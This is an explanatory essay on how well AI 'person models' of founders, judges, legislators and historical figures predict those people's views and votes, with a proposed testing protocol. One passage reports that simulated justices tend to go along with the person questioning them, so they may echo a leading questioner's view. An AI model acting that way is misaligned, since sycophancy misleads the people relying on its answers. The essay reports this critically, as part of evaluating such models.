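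To see how often such material was available, the researchers had Opus 5.5 search 200 transcripts for each survey answer. The transcripts contained or implied the answer to about 70% of questions about facts and behavior, but 26% of those about political attitudes and votes and 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. People almost never stated their answer to a moral question outright, even in two hours of talk that included their politics and what they valued most. The model therefore usually had to rely on less direct evidence for the subjects on which an estate would most want guidance.

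A dead person's estate may not have the data needed to train the fine-tuned model in the table, even though that model looks like the best choice. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights, on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the same questions it would later be asked. A conventional machine-learning program trained similarly on survey answers, with about 840 people's responses to each question, scored 72.6%. Trustees could in principle put a new question to several hundred living people and train a model on their answers, which would help to the extent that the dead person resembled them.

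The combined model was slightly less accurate at predicting later answers. It scored 72.8% against the answers people gave in the same round as the interview, and 70.7% against the answers the same people gave two weeks later. If the baseline stayed the same, the share of the gap closed fell from 67% to about 56%. The demographic model's score barely changed. The combined model had apparently picked up in part on how people felt at the time, or how they happened to read a question, and this no longer applied two weeks later.

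### Telling people apart

A model's accuracy can come from information about people in general as well as information about this person. The right kind of correlation can separate the two. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means one doesn't help predict the other.

Imagine that two directors each rate five proposals, from a staff party to a pay cut. A model that knows nothing about either director can guess that both will like the party and dislike the pay cut, so its ratings will correlate well with each director's across the five proposals. To test whether it can tell the directors apart, we can take one proposal at a time and check whether the model predicts a higher rating for the director who liked it more. This second calculation is a correlation across people, which tells us little with two directors but is informative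 with a thousand participants.

The two calculations gave very different results in the games played for money. In one game, a participant divided $5 with a stranger who had no say. In another, four people each decided how much of their $4 to put into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Across the five games, the choices of the model given only demographics correlated 0.56 with each person's, because it could predict which games draw larger amounts from almost everyone. Across people within a single game, its correlation was 0.04. With interviews and survey answers, that correlation was 0.11, while participants' own choices correlated 0.44 with their choices on a retest.

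The extra material didn't make the errors smaller either. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The demographic model was off by 0.27, the combined model by 0.29, and people's own second choices by 0.21. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

Much of this comes from the base model. With no information about anyone, Opus 5.5 gave the other player half its money in a trust game and put half into the common pot in a cooperation game. Adding full two-hour interviews and survey answers raised its averages only slightly, to 52% and 56%. The real participants were more trusting and cooperative, giving 68% and contributing 74%. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's stated values but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is involved.

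These games are small, but they are the only part of the study in which people had to trade one thing they wanted against another and accept the result. The participants' own inconsistency shows that such choices are noisy, but the models still fell far short of the participants' level of consistency.

### Nineteen new studies

Much other work on digital twins uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 US adults' answers to more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists its contents as 19 personality tests, 11 measures of cognitive ability, and a variety of economic choices, experiments on biases and questions about prices. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a model receives 500 of a person's answers and predicts 88 others. The dataset's creators reported 71.7% accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human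 Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is about 87.7% of retest agreement, which is how closely people match their own earlier answers when asked again. The creators had not compared their models with ones given only demographic information.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison in 19 new studies of the same people. They publicly registered the 164 outcomes in advance so that they couldn't pick flattering ones afterwards. The topics included hiring algorithms, online privacy, politics, luxury goods and whether someone would share a misleading news story. They used GPT-4.1 as the base model and included all of the person's answers, more than 500 of them, in each prompt.

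Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses. It takes the distance between the person's answer and the model's, divides it by the length of the scale and subtracts the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The averages were:

- 0.748 with the full profile
- 0.746 with demographics only
- 0.734 with no information about the person
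- 0.629 with random answers

The difference between the full profile and demographics was too small to distinguish from chance. Giving the model five hundred of a person's answers improved its predictions by 0.014 over those of a model given no information about that person.

A model can score well on this measure without distinguishing between people. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75. The correlation across people is therefore more informative. It averaged 0.197 with full profiles, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no profile. (The last isn't zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.) The full profiles helped, but squaring 0.197 gives about 0.04, so the models' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people on a typical question.

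Peng and colleagues use a small example to show how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model predicts 3 for both, and a full-profile model predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the full-profile model's predictions show which person feels less in control. That might be enough for a marketer deciding whom to send a leaflet, but not for an executor who wants to know what one person would have said.

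The weak predictions may be partly due to the questions and the profiles. The researchers trained a conventional machine-learning program on the same profiles plus up to 650 other people's answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. They don't give retest figures for the new studies, so we can't tell how much of the remaining variation came from people answering inconsistently. The language models used no other people's answers but did as well as the conventional program did with about 180 people's, which is useful if the aim is to avoid running a survey.

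### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the errors, and Park and colleagues later checked for the same five with a newer model and different data.

The models vary too little from person to person, which Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the models' answers varied less than the people's. On average, the answers of a model given a person's full profile were also closer to those of a model with no profile than to that person's. Opus 5.5 did better when given interviews and surveys. Its answers matched the person's on 73% of survey questions and matched the ones it gave with no information about the person on 64%. When it was given only demographics, its answers were still closer to the ones it gave with no information.

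When a model moves away from the generic answer, it tends to move toward a stereotype. The full-profile models in the 19 studies resembled demographics-only models even more closely than they resembled the generic one. Richer material reduced this problem in Park and colleagues' data, but the combined model still agreed with the demographic prediction 69% of the time, only about four points less often than with the real person.

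Accuracy also varies between groups. In the 19 studies, it was higher for people with more education and income, and for political moderates. Park and colleagues also found the least educated and poorest participants hardest to predict, but these participants changed their own answers most between the two rounds, which may explain some of the gap. However, the interview-based models were least accurate for moderates. This difference might come from the scoring, since a distance-based measure favors predictions near the middle, where moderates often are, while an exact-match measure favors predictable party-line answers.

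The fourth distortion is ideological, but not simply partisan. In the 19 studies, the models' answers showed more belief that people are fair and trustworthy, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts' answers did. Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to left or right in their combined model. A founder's model could still give noticeably more favorable answers about human nature, or about automation, than the founder would have.

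Finally, the models answer more accurately and rationally than the people they are meant to predict. Peng and colleagues found that they tended to answer factual questions perfectly and avoid common errors of judgment. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found the same with six other base models. In one classic experiment, people see an arbitrary number before estimating how many African countries there are, and their estimates shift toward that number. Several models answered 54 regardless of the number, which is correct but doesn't predict people's estimates.

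Tests that use famous experiments can fail to detect hyper-rationality in a model. Most people keep the option a form has preselected, and the models in the 19 studies reproduced this strongly in a well-known version of the experiment but not in a new one. They had probably learned the published result from their training text. A test of a model of a founder would have the same problem if it used decisions that business schools have taught for decades.

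Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers removed about half of the typical discrepancy across eight statistical measures of distortion. The only distortion they did not reduce was hyper-rationality in the games.

### Why the two studies disagree

Person models look rather good in one study and nearly pointless in the other, partly because of differences in measurement. As Peng and colleagues point out, the high correlations in the 2024 interview study were across questions, where general knowledge about people can account for most of the result. But the November 2026 version also gives correlations across people for the survey, and these are 0.64 for questions with ordered answers and 0.76 for yes-or-no questions. The method behind those two figures is designed for answers in categories and usually gives higher numbers than an ordinary correlation, but not by enough to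 explain the gap between 0.20 and 0.64.

The base model matters less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and their best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. On the original Twin-2K-500 questions, Zhang and Ma's models scored between 67.8% and 72.0%, close to the dataset creators' initial result. In the interview study, moving from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by more than four points, but it did so even when the models were given only demographics. Having the interview and survey answers added about 12 points with either model, so the newer model was better at predicting Americans' answers in general.

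Accuracy seems to depend heavily on how new the questions are. In the interview study, the model predicted withheld survey items while it had access to the rest of the person's answers. For example, when predicting whether someone thought sex before marriage was wrong, it had that person's answer about sex between teenagers. In the 2024 version, the researchers also tried removing every question in the same category, and a model built from survey, personality and game answers then reached 0.76 of retest agreement. GPT-4o later reached 0.82 when they removed only the target question. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of people and questions, but accuracy was lower, as expected, when related questions were removed. In the 19 studies, few such related questions were available to the model.

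The studies also used different kinds of material. More than half of the Twin-2K-500 profile consists of personality items, which may have little to do with whether somebody shares a news story. When Zhang and Ma predicted personality scores, giving the model only the most relevant answers worked nearly as well as giving it everything. Wang and colleagues tested whether relevance explained the difference by choosing a subject that suited the profiles. They predicted what Democrats and Republicans believe the other side thinks of them, a question to which a person's party is directly relevant. Newer models and richer information improved some scores, but the predictions still weren't reliably informative enough about individuals to let the researchers question fewer people.

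The games are probably the best evidence that good results depend heavily on having material close to the question. Opus 5.5 did well on the survey, but with the same participants and interviews, its correlation across people fell to 0.11 in the games. No transcript contained anything about how the person would play, and the model could find a basis for inferring it in about one case in twenty. A founder's archive might contain forty speeches on quality control and nothing about layoffs, and a single accuracy score for his model would hide the difference in accuracy between the two topics.

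### One unusual person

People build models of founders and senators because those figures were unusual. But unusual people are the hardest to predict from weak evidence, even for a perfect forecaster.

Suppose answers to a question follow a bell curve, and one man's view is two standard deviations from the mean, further to one side than about 98% of people's. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out answers are.) If a model makes the best possible use of its evidence and its predictions correlate with the truth at r, its predictions for people like him will average 2 × r² standard deviations from the mean. With r at 0.64, as on the survey, that is about 0.8. With r at 0.20, as in the 19 new studies, it is 0.08, and the model would describe him as very nearly average. When evidence is weak, a guess near the middle is the right guess for most people, but it will be far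 off for the few with extreme views.

Zhang and Ma found that, on every task in the Twin-2K-500 test, models guessed too low for people with high scores and too high for people with low ones. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The models did best on people with moderate traits. For people at the extremes, they often stayed near the center, or did well at one end of a trait and badly at the other. Models given posts didn't consistently do better than models given no text, and adding more posts didn't reliably help.

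The models in that experiment, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old, and a current one might predict better from the same posts. But Facebook posts are much closer than a structured interview to what most people leave behind when they die, because they weren't written to answer a researcher's questions.

Models also make people seem more consistent than they are. Among the participants in the interview study, the average correlation between an attitude and the person's overall ideology was 0.26. It was 0.38 in the combined model and 0.57 in the model given only demographics. Zhang and Ma found a similar pattern in personality tests, where items measuring the same trait often correlated more strongly in the models' answers than in people's. If a senator voted with her party on everything except prisons, a model would tend to predict that she would vote with it on prisons too.

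Figures from Park and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often a good model predicts such exceptions. On about 43 of 100 survey questions, a person's answer differs from the generic answer, which is the one Opus 5.5 gives when it has no information about anybody. The combined model departs from the generic answer on 36 questions, and about 24 of those departures match the person's actual answer. The model is therefore right about two-thirds of the time when it departs from the generic answer, but it predicts only a little over half of the person's 43 distinctive answers. On most of the others it gives the generic answer.

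The misses would matter more for someone who departs from the generic answer more often than these volunteers did. These scores are also all averages over many people, so a model of one founder could be far more or less accurate than average. Finding out would require testing the model on him while he is alive.

Several of these weaknesses affect predictions of decisions about values. Interviews contain little direct evidence about moral attitudes. In the 19 studies, the correlation across people was lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more respectable than the others. On questions of the second kind, the models seemed to lean toward the respectable answer. Zhang and Ma also tested omission bias, the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by doing nothing. In a standard scenario, roughly 45% of people typically refuse a risky vaccine,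 but Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for five models. For some people, reluctance to cause harm through action is a considered principle, and a model that replaces it with a calculation without making the change visible misrepresents their ethics.

Models can also overreact to details in a briefing. In five experiments, Park and colleagues gave participants different versions of a scenario, such as one in which a nursing home employee switched patients' medications either deliberately or by accident. By the standard measure of effect size, changing the version typically affected the models about five times as much as it affected people, partly because the models' answers varied so little and partly because the change shifted them further. If trustees add one alarming fact to a briefing, the model's verdict may therefore change a lot when the real person's would barely have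 changed.

Zhang and Ma used surveys from successive stages of the COVID-19 pandemic and told models the date and what had just happened. The models usually identified the period correctly, but their predictions did not improve. Writing "it is June 2004" at the top of a prompt is therefore probably not enough to produce the views the publisher held then.

No one in these experiments had to choose between two things they had spent their lives defending, which is the kind of choice the newspaper trustees need the publisher's model to make. The survey questions were mostly new ones on familiar subjects, and the games involved a few dollars. Judges and legislators make harder choices in public, often for decades, and researchers can check a model against their votes.

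## Testing models of judges, legislators and historical figures

A date-split test builds a person model from the earlier part of someone's record and tests it on the later part. For a judge who sat for thirty years before she died, a researcher can build the model from her first twenty years of opinions, ask it about the cases she decided in the last ten, and compare its answers with her votes. The test works for anyone who left a long, dated record, including a founder whose company kept its board minutes. It also resembles the real task, because a model of a dead person always has to answer later questions from earlier evidence.

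Researchers have run many such tests on the US Supreme Court because its nine justices vote in public. In an early one, Sil Hamilton (2023) trained nine models, each on one justice's opinions. Together, the models did better than chance at predicting the Court's decisions in 96 cases. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a single model of all the sitting justices on fifteen years of filings, oral arguments and decisions, then tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It correctly predicted 74% of the justices' votes and 82% of the case outcomes. In a forecasting contest on the same term, people correctly predicted 80% of the votes and 76% of the outcomes.

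The model could do worse on votes and better on outcomes because the pivotal votes decide a case. Adam Feldman, who writes about Supreme Court statistics, points out that a forecaster can get most of the votes in a case right and still pick the wrong winner. For a model of one person, the relevant figure is the percentage of votes predicted correctly.

The model's 74% accuracy also depended partly on the questions the justices themselves asked at oral argument in the case it was predicting. When Stiglitz trained a version without the arguments, accuracy fell a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor and hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A justice who has died can't ask questions in a new case, so a fair test of a model of her would leave her questions out.

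### Rulings in the training text

A builder can keep the judge's last ten years of opinions out of the prompt, but the base model's training text may already contain them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) examines a case that a US appeals court decided in January 2018. The researchers asked a model to forecast the ruling using only information from before it. The model gave a probability of exactly zero to the outcome that didn't happen, but all five claims in its explanation described the court's decision, and one gave the date. When the researchers used methods that removed the leaked facts, that probability rose to 15%, which still favored the correct outcome but left room for doubt.

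Telling a model to ignore later events therefore isn't enough. *TEMPO* (2026) found the same on several forecasting tasks, and restricting retrieved documents by date didn't solve the problem either. Retrieval often made it worse by bringing in later material closely related to the question. Leaks of later information were rare on the legal task, at no more than 4%, because legal reasoning mostly rests on older precedents. But even when the average is low, a model may fully recall a particular case. Famous cases are the most likely to be in the training text, and they are also the ones people would choose to test a model of a famous judge.

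The documents describing a case can also reveal the result. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examined predictions of UK employment tribunal decisions, for which researchers usually have only text written after the judgment. Models trained on that text picked up hints about who had won. Using the original claim forms and replies would avoid this, but researchers mostly can't get them. A founder's archive may have the same problem if his secretary wrote up the arguments for and against a merger after he had rejected it.

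*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends is an uninformative test for leaks. Four leading models failed this test on questions whose answers they could not have memorized, because every answer came after their training data ended. Models legitimately have more information about times close to that date, so their forecasts get worse with distance whether or not anything leaked. Zhang and Stadie propose comparing the suspect questions with similar ones known to be free of leaks.

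Researchers can test a model of a living legislator by waiting for new votes, which can't have been in the model's training data. A dead person's whole public record is older than any current base model, so the model may have already seen the decisions used to test it.

### A justice in fourteen numbers

Another approach is to hide who the person is. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, did this in a test called LePhilBench, published in October. They chose 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. The authors of the two opinions gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no legal question, and a model had to predict each author's answer in three steps:

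1. The model reads the opinions that the justice wrote before this case and classifies each on fourteen dimensions. One is whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose, and another is whether courts should defer to the government. An opinion scores −1 for one side, +1 for the other and 0 if there is no clear evidence.
2. On each dimension, software averages the scores that aren't zero. If a justice relied on text in six opinions and on purpose in two, the average is (−6 + 2) ÷ 8, or −0.5.
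3. The model receives the facts, the legal question and the fourteen averages, and predicts the answer. It gets neither the justice's name nor any indication of whether the justice dissented.

For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also ran the test without the profile. The model then has the same information about both authors, so any answer it gives is right for one and wrong for the other, and its overall accuracy must be 50%. The models gave the Court's answer about 91% of the time, whereas always giving the more common of "yes" and "no" would have matched the Court in only 57% of cases.

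| Information given to the model | Authors of Court opinions | Authors of dissents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, average of ten models | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Profile, average of ten models | 82.9% | 40.5% | 61.7% |
| Profile, best model (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |

The profiles contained information about the justices. They raised the models' accuracy on dissents by 31 points and lowered it on Court opinions by 8. If the profiles had only made the models less sure of the Court's answer, the gain and the loss would have been equal. With a profile, the models gave the dissenting answer for 41% of the dissenters but for only 17% of the justices who wrote for the Court.

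In about 59% of the dissents, the models still predicted that the justice would agree with the ruling she had written against. Zheng and colleagues think that without a profile the models were mostly recalling rulings. This is plausible because the models came out in 2026 and the newest case in the collection dates from June 2025. The Court's ruling may also have looked legally stronger on the facts given. In either case, the base model started from the accepted answer, and evidence about the individual changed its prediction in less than half of the cases where it should have. A model of a founder who rejected his industry's accepted wisdom would probably make the same kind of error.

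A base model's own opinions may add to this pull. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' hypothetical votes in 1,749 Supreme Court cases with the justices' actual votes. The models' votes were more alike than the justices', and most models agreed about equally often with the Republican and Democratic appointees. This is partly because many cases are decided almost unanimously, but it means that a justice far from the middle differs from the models' default.

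Models also tend to go along with the person asking. In Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026), simulated justices questioned lawyers who were rehearsing their arguments. Even the best simulators objected less than 40% of the time when the lawyers deliberately broke courtroom decorum, and they detected less than 10% of the cases in which a lawyer switched to the opponent's argument halfway through. If an heir asks a model of his mother a leading question, it may therefore repeat his own view instead of giving hers.

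LePhilBench also offers evidence on how to model people who change their minds. When Zheng and colleagues halved an opinion's weight for every five years of age, instead of counting all earlier opinions equally, the average gain over having no profile rose only from 11.7 to 11.9 points. Using just the latest evidence on each dimension reduced the gain to 8.8 points. This supports Schwitzgebel's warning, made about the Dennett model, against relying heavily on a small amount of recent text.

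Even without a name, a base model that has learned a lot about the justices might recognize one from fourteen numbers, and Zheng and colleagues suggest further tests with unfamiliar cases and invented profiles. It is also hard to separate a justice's legal philosophy from ordinary politics. When the researchers removed the dimension closest to politics, conservatism versus liberalism, the models still gained 10.1 points. But Republican and Democratic appointees also tend to differ on some of the remaining dimensions, such as whether the Constitution's meaning is fixed.

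### Votes that party would predict

A model can predict a vote correctly without capturing anything particular to the voter. According to Feldman, the Supreme Court has historically ruled for the side that brought the appeal at least 66% of the time, so anyone can predict about two-thirds of outcomes without reading a case. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a more accurate algorithm, by Guimera and Sales-Pardo, that predicts a justice's vote from the other eight justices' votes in the same case and everyone's votes in earlier cases. It was right 83% of the time without using any information about what the cases were about.

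In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. They concluded that much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

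Legislators are even easier to predict from their party. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, built models of members from their tweets and used them to predict votes on 13 bills. For each bill, ChatGPT wrote 20 questions, and software found each member's most relevant earlier tweet for each question. Llama 3 8B, told that it was the member, then wrote a new tweet answering the question. The researchers converted these new tweets into numbers and used them to map the members, with those who gave similar answers close together. They predicted each member's vote from how the member's nearest neighbors on the map had voted on the same bill.

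The method's median accuracy across the bills was 0.87. On some bills, it was less accurate than predicting that every member would vote with their party, but it did better on bills where the party line was a poor guide. Across four bills that reached the Senate, senators were more likely to vote against their party if they were close on the map to House members of the same party who had done so. The map therefore seems to contain some information beyond party membership. Helm and colleagues note that their accuracy figures are somewhat too high because they chose the best number of neighbors after seeing the results.

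A map drawn from the members' real tweets alone had a median accuracy of only 0.62. Helm and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that Llama can turn tweets with little bearing on a vote into text that helps predict it. But the prompt contained the member's name, so Llama may have added information about that member from its training text, including their party. Some of the votes took place years before Llama 3 came out in 2024, so its training text may have covered them too.

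The method also depends on colleagues having voted on the same bill. It could still place a dead senator on a map of today's Congress if her speeches replaced the tweets. It would then predict that she would vote like the living members whose words most resembled hers, even though the parties may have changed a great deal since she spoke.

The European Parliament is a harder test because its members belong both to national parties and to Europe-wide groups, which sometimes disagree. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, predicted 27,770 individual votes on 47 proposals from 2024. Their prompt gave a member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and group. It then included speeches from the debate, with the names of politicians and parties removed. The model could vote for, vote against or abstain.

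About 77% of the real votes were in favor, so a model that always answered "for" would be about 77% accurate. Kreutner and colleagues therefore used the weighted F1 score. For each of the three options, F1 combines how often the model is right when it picks that option with the share of real votes for that option that it predicts correctly. The overall score averages the three F1 scores, giving more weight to common options. Always answering "for" scores 0.666, while the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.793.

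Most of the useful information was about party. The researchers tested which personal details mattered using a smaller Llama model, which scored 0.681 with only a member's name. Adding the national party raised this to 0.722, and adding all the other details raised it only to 0.728. This fits what political scientists have found about these members, whose national parties control whether they can stand again. It also means a good score mostly measures how well the model predicts parties.

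The errors were largest for members far from the base model's own position. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B no identity, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, much like the center-left and liberal groups. Its predictions were best for centrist and progressive members and worst for the far left and the right. It almost never predicted an abstention.

Kreutner and colleagues then rewrote the speeches to argue the opposite case. The simulated votes of centrist members mostly stayed the same, while those of members at the political extremes changed much more often. The researchers acknowledge that differences in the length of the rewritten speeches may explain part of this. If the result holds, a model of someone with unusual convictions is less accurate and easier to sway with arguments.

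Models can sometimes predict a person's choices better than a party label does. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programs. Models fine-tuned on some of these choices predicted the others better than a rule that assumed each volunteer always prefers the proposals of the candidate on their side. Ordinary citizens can mix policies from both sides, which legislators under party discipline often can't do.

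A correct vote doesn't show that the model has found the person's reasons. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the official justification of each. The models did well on routine proposals, such as those that bring an EU directive into national law. For politically unusual proposals, they gave plausible reasons that had no basis in the official justification.

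### Hamilton and the musical

Historical figures pose another problem because other people have written far more about them than they wrote themselves. In his talk *The Miranda Hypothesis*, the data scientist Jacob E. Thomas (2026) argues that a model asked to speak as a famous person produces a composite of popular portrayals. The title refers to Lin-Manuel Miranda, who wrote the 2015 musical *Hamilton* about Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary.

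Thomas asked a model playing Hamilton why he worked so hard. It replied, "I came from nothing. An orphan, an immigrant", and then talked about building a nation and leaving a legacy. Asked about slavery, it called itself a lifelong opponent and said it had belonged to the New York Manumission Society. Hamilton did belong to that society, but he also handled transactions involving enslaved people for his in-laws and clients, and he depended politically on slaveholders whom he didn't publicly oppose. The answer didn't mention that historians still dispute how to judge this record.

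Thomas attributes this to the volume of text about the musical. The Federalist Papers, many of which Hamilton wrote, come to about 175,000 words, far fewer than the reviews, lyrics, lesson plans and online discussion of the musical. Training a model to predict the next word treats a letter from 1789 the same as a recent post. The people whose ratings developers use to improve a model may also prefer the Hamilton they already know.

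This is plausible, but so far Thomas has only illustrated it. Nobody has measured how much of the model's Hamilton comes from the musical, and popular biographies told the story of the ambitious orphan before the show opened. The broader criticism doesn't depend on the musical. Evaluators asked whether an answer sounds like Hamilton will pass the composite, because it matches how most of them think he sounded.

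Anachronism is easier to check for in a second example. Thomas questioned a model meant to represent Abraham Lincoln in 1847, when he was a congressman attacking President Polk's war with Mexico and the Civil War was fourteen years away. Thomas asked when a president may go to war without Congress. Its answer defended emergency powers and added that "history has vindicated those who acted to preserve the Union". In February 1848 Lincoln wrote to William Herndon that Congress held the power to declare war as a protection against rulers who drag their people into wars while claiming to act for their good.

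Thomas's remedy is to give the model only what the person had written by a chosen date and have a historian check whether the person could have made each argument at that time. The planned experiment uses Lincoln in 1847, 1858, 1860 and 1862–65. AI Engineer's *The Miranda Hypothesis* (2026), a written account of the talk, describes the design. The model answers five questions for each period under three conditions: with only the date, with Lincoln's writings from the period, and with a modern biography. The scoring gives 40% of the marks for avoiding anachronism, 35% for agreement with the documents, 25% for plausibility in context and none for sounding like Lincoln.

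Thomas predicts that the date alone will produce the most anachronism and Lincoln's own writings the least. The biography should produce coherent but misleading answers, because a biographer knows how the life turned out and shapes the account to fit. Thomas had no results at the time of the talk.

The Herndon letter would be a good held-out answer for the 1847 model, since a strict cutoff excludes it from the sources. But a current base model was very probably trained on the letter and a great deal of commentary on it, and limiting the documents in the prompt does not undo that training.

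### Base models that stop at a date

Some researchers have therefore trained base models from scratch on old text. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Its makers avoided using modern AI systems to read scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and mentions another family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

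*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a direct test of whether such a cutoff works. The researchers measured the probability that their model, TypewriterLM, assigned to descriptions of events from different years. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, while Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed little change over time. The researchers also had to teach TypewriterLM to answer questions. Developers usually do this with examples written by another AI model, but those would have introduced modern attitudes, so the researchers took the answers directly from historical documents.

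These models are small by current standards and learn from far less text, so they probably reason less well than current models. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) made conversational models with similar cutoffs for forecasting, and describe the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound. A builder could use both an old-text model and a current one. If the two predict a person's later decisions equally well, the current model's score probably doesn't depend on having seen those decisions.

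For the newspaper publisher, a base model whose training data ended in 2004 would have no information about what later happened to print, which suits a snapshot verdict from that year. To judge later questions, it would need a briefing on everything since. Writing that briefing would be a lot of work, but the trustees could read all of it.

A cutoff still doesn't isolate one person. Thomas points out that a model trained only on text from before 1789 would avoid the musical but would blend everything that Hamilton's contemporaries, including his enemies, had written about him. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that giving a modern model a few examples of period writing in the prompt was generally ineffective. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples imitated a period's style fairly well, but readers could still tell the results from real text.

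### How to test a person model

A family, company or court that wants to rely on a person model could combine the best features of these tests. A reasonable protocol has six parts:

1. Seal some answers while the person is alive. The person answers a couple of hundred questions in private, including some that set their values against each other, and a lawyer keeps the answers from the builder. Because nobody has published them, no base model can have learned them. The person should answer some again a few months later to give a figure for retest agreement. Once the builder has seen the scores and adjusted the model, those questions are used up.
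2. Split the archive by date. This is the main option for someone who died without sealing any answers. Testers should use papers written before each decision and prefer decisions that never became public. They should also try several splits. A model built from a founder's papers up to 1970 can predict his decisions in 1971, 1975 and 1985, and the scores will suggest how fast accuracy falls with time.
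3. Compare the model with simple baselines. These include the base model without the record, the usual answer among the person's colleagues, and the party line where there is one. Testers should also give the model somebody else's record. If a rival's papers produce the same verdict, the verdict came from the base model. The most informative score covers only the questions on which the person departed from the baselines.
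4. Have two teams build models independently, with different base models and their own choice of documents. If the models disagree, the answer depends on the builder. Agreement is weaker evidence, because base models learn from much of the same text and share many biases.
5. Ask for probabilities. A standard penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while always saying 50% costs 0.25. A model whose average penalty is above 0.25 is worse than no forecast.
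6. Let the model decline, and check that it does so when it should. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), researchers removed the correct answer from 1,670 of 5,314 multiple-choice questions about US court rulings, so that "none of these" became correct. Testers of a person model could similarly remove every document on some subject and see whether the model still gives a confident answer about it.

A score based on few questions is imprecise. If a model gets 36 out of 50 right, it scores 72%, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so a baseline of 60% would be at the edge of that range. With 200 questions, the margin falls to about 6 points. Few people will answer 200 hard questions for a model they will never use, and someone who died unexpectedly won't have answered any.

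Even a model that passed all six parts could fail in ways the protocol can't detect. People don't have to act on their sealed answers, so a founder may sincerely write that he would never close a plant and then close one when the bank calls in a loan. Real decisions avoid this problem, but people make them under pressure. Helm and colleagues suggest that some Republicans who voted against the 2021 pandemic relief bill may have been showing loyalty to their party rather than their own policy preference. A model can predict such votes perfectly and be wrong about what the legislators believed.

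A date split also can't detect gaps that run through the whole archive. If a family burned the letters about a founder's quarrel with his brother, those letters are missing from both the papers used to build the model and the papers used to test it. Their absence may even raise the model's score, because the remaining papers are more consistent than the founder was.

A model can't be tested on questions that arose after the person's death, because the person left no answers to check against. Testers can measure how accuracy declines over ten or fifteen years of the person's life, but the person was still reading the news and talking to friends during those years, and their later papers reflect that. The questions people most want to ask the model may be about circumstances unlike anything in the person's lifetime.

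None of the newspaper publisher's decisions required her to choose between her concerns, so a model that weighed them wrongly could pass a test on her later decisions, whatever the cutoff date, and still be wrong about the council-funded news site.

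## Whether a model adds anything to the record the person left

Doctors often need a treatment decision from a patient who can no longer make one. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stopped at home. An ambulance crew revived her, but the lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

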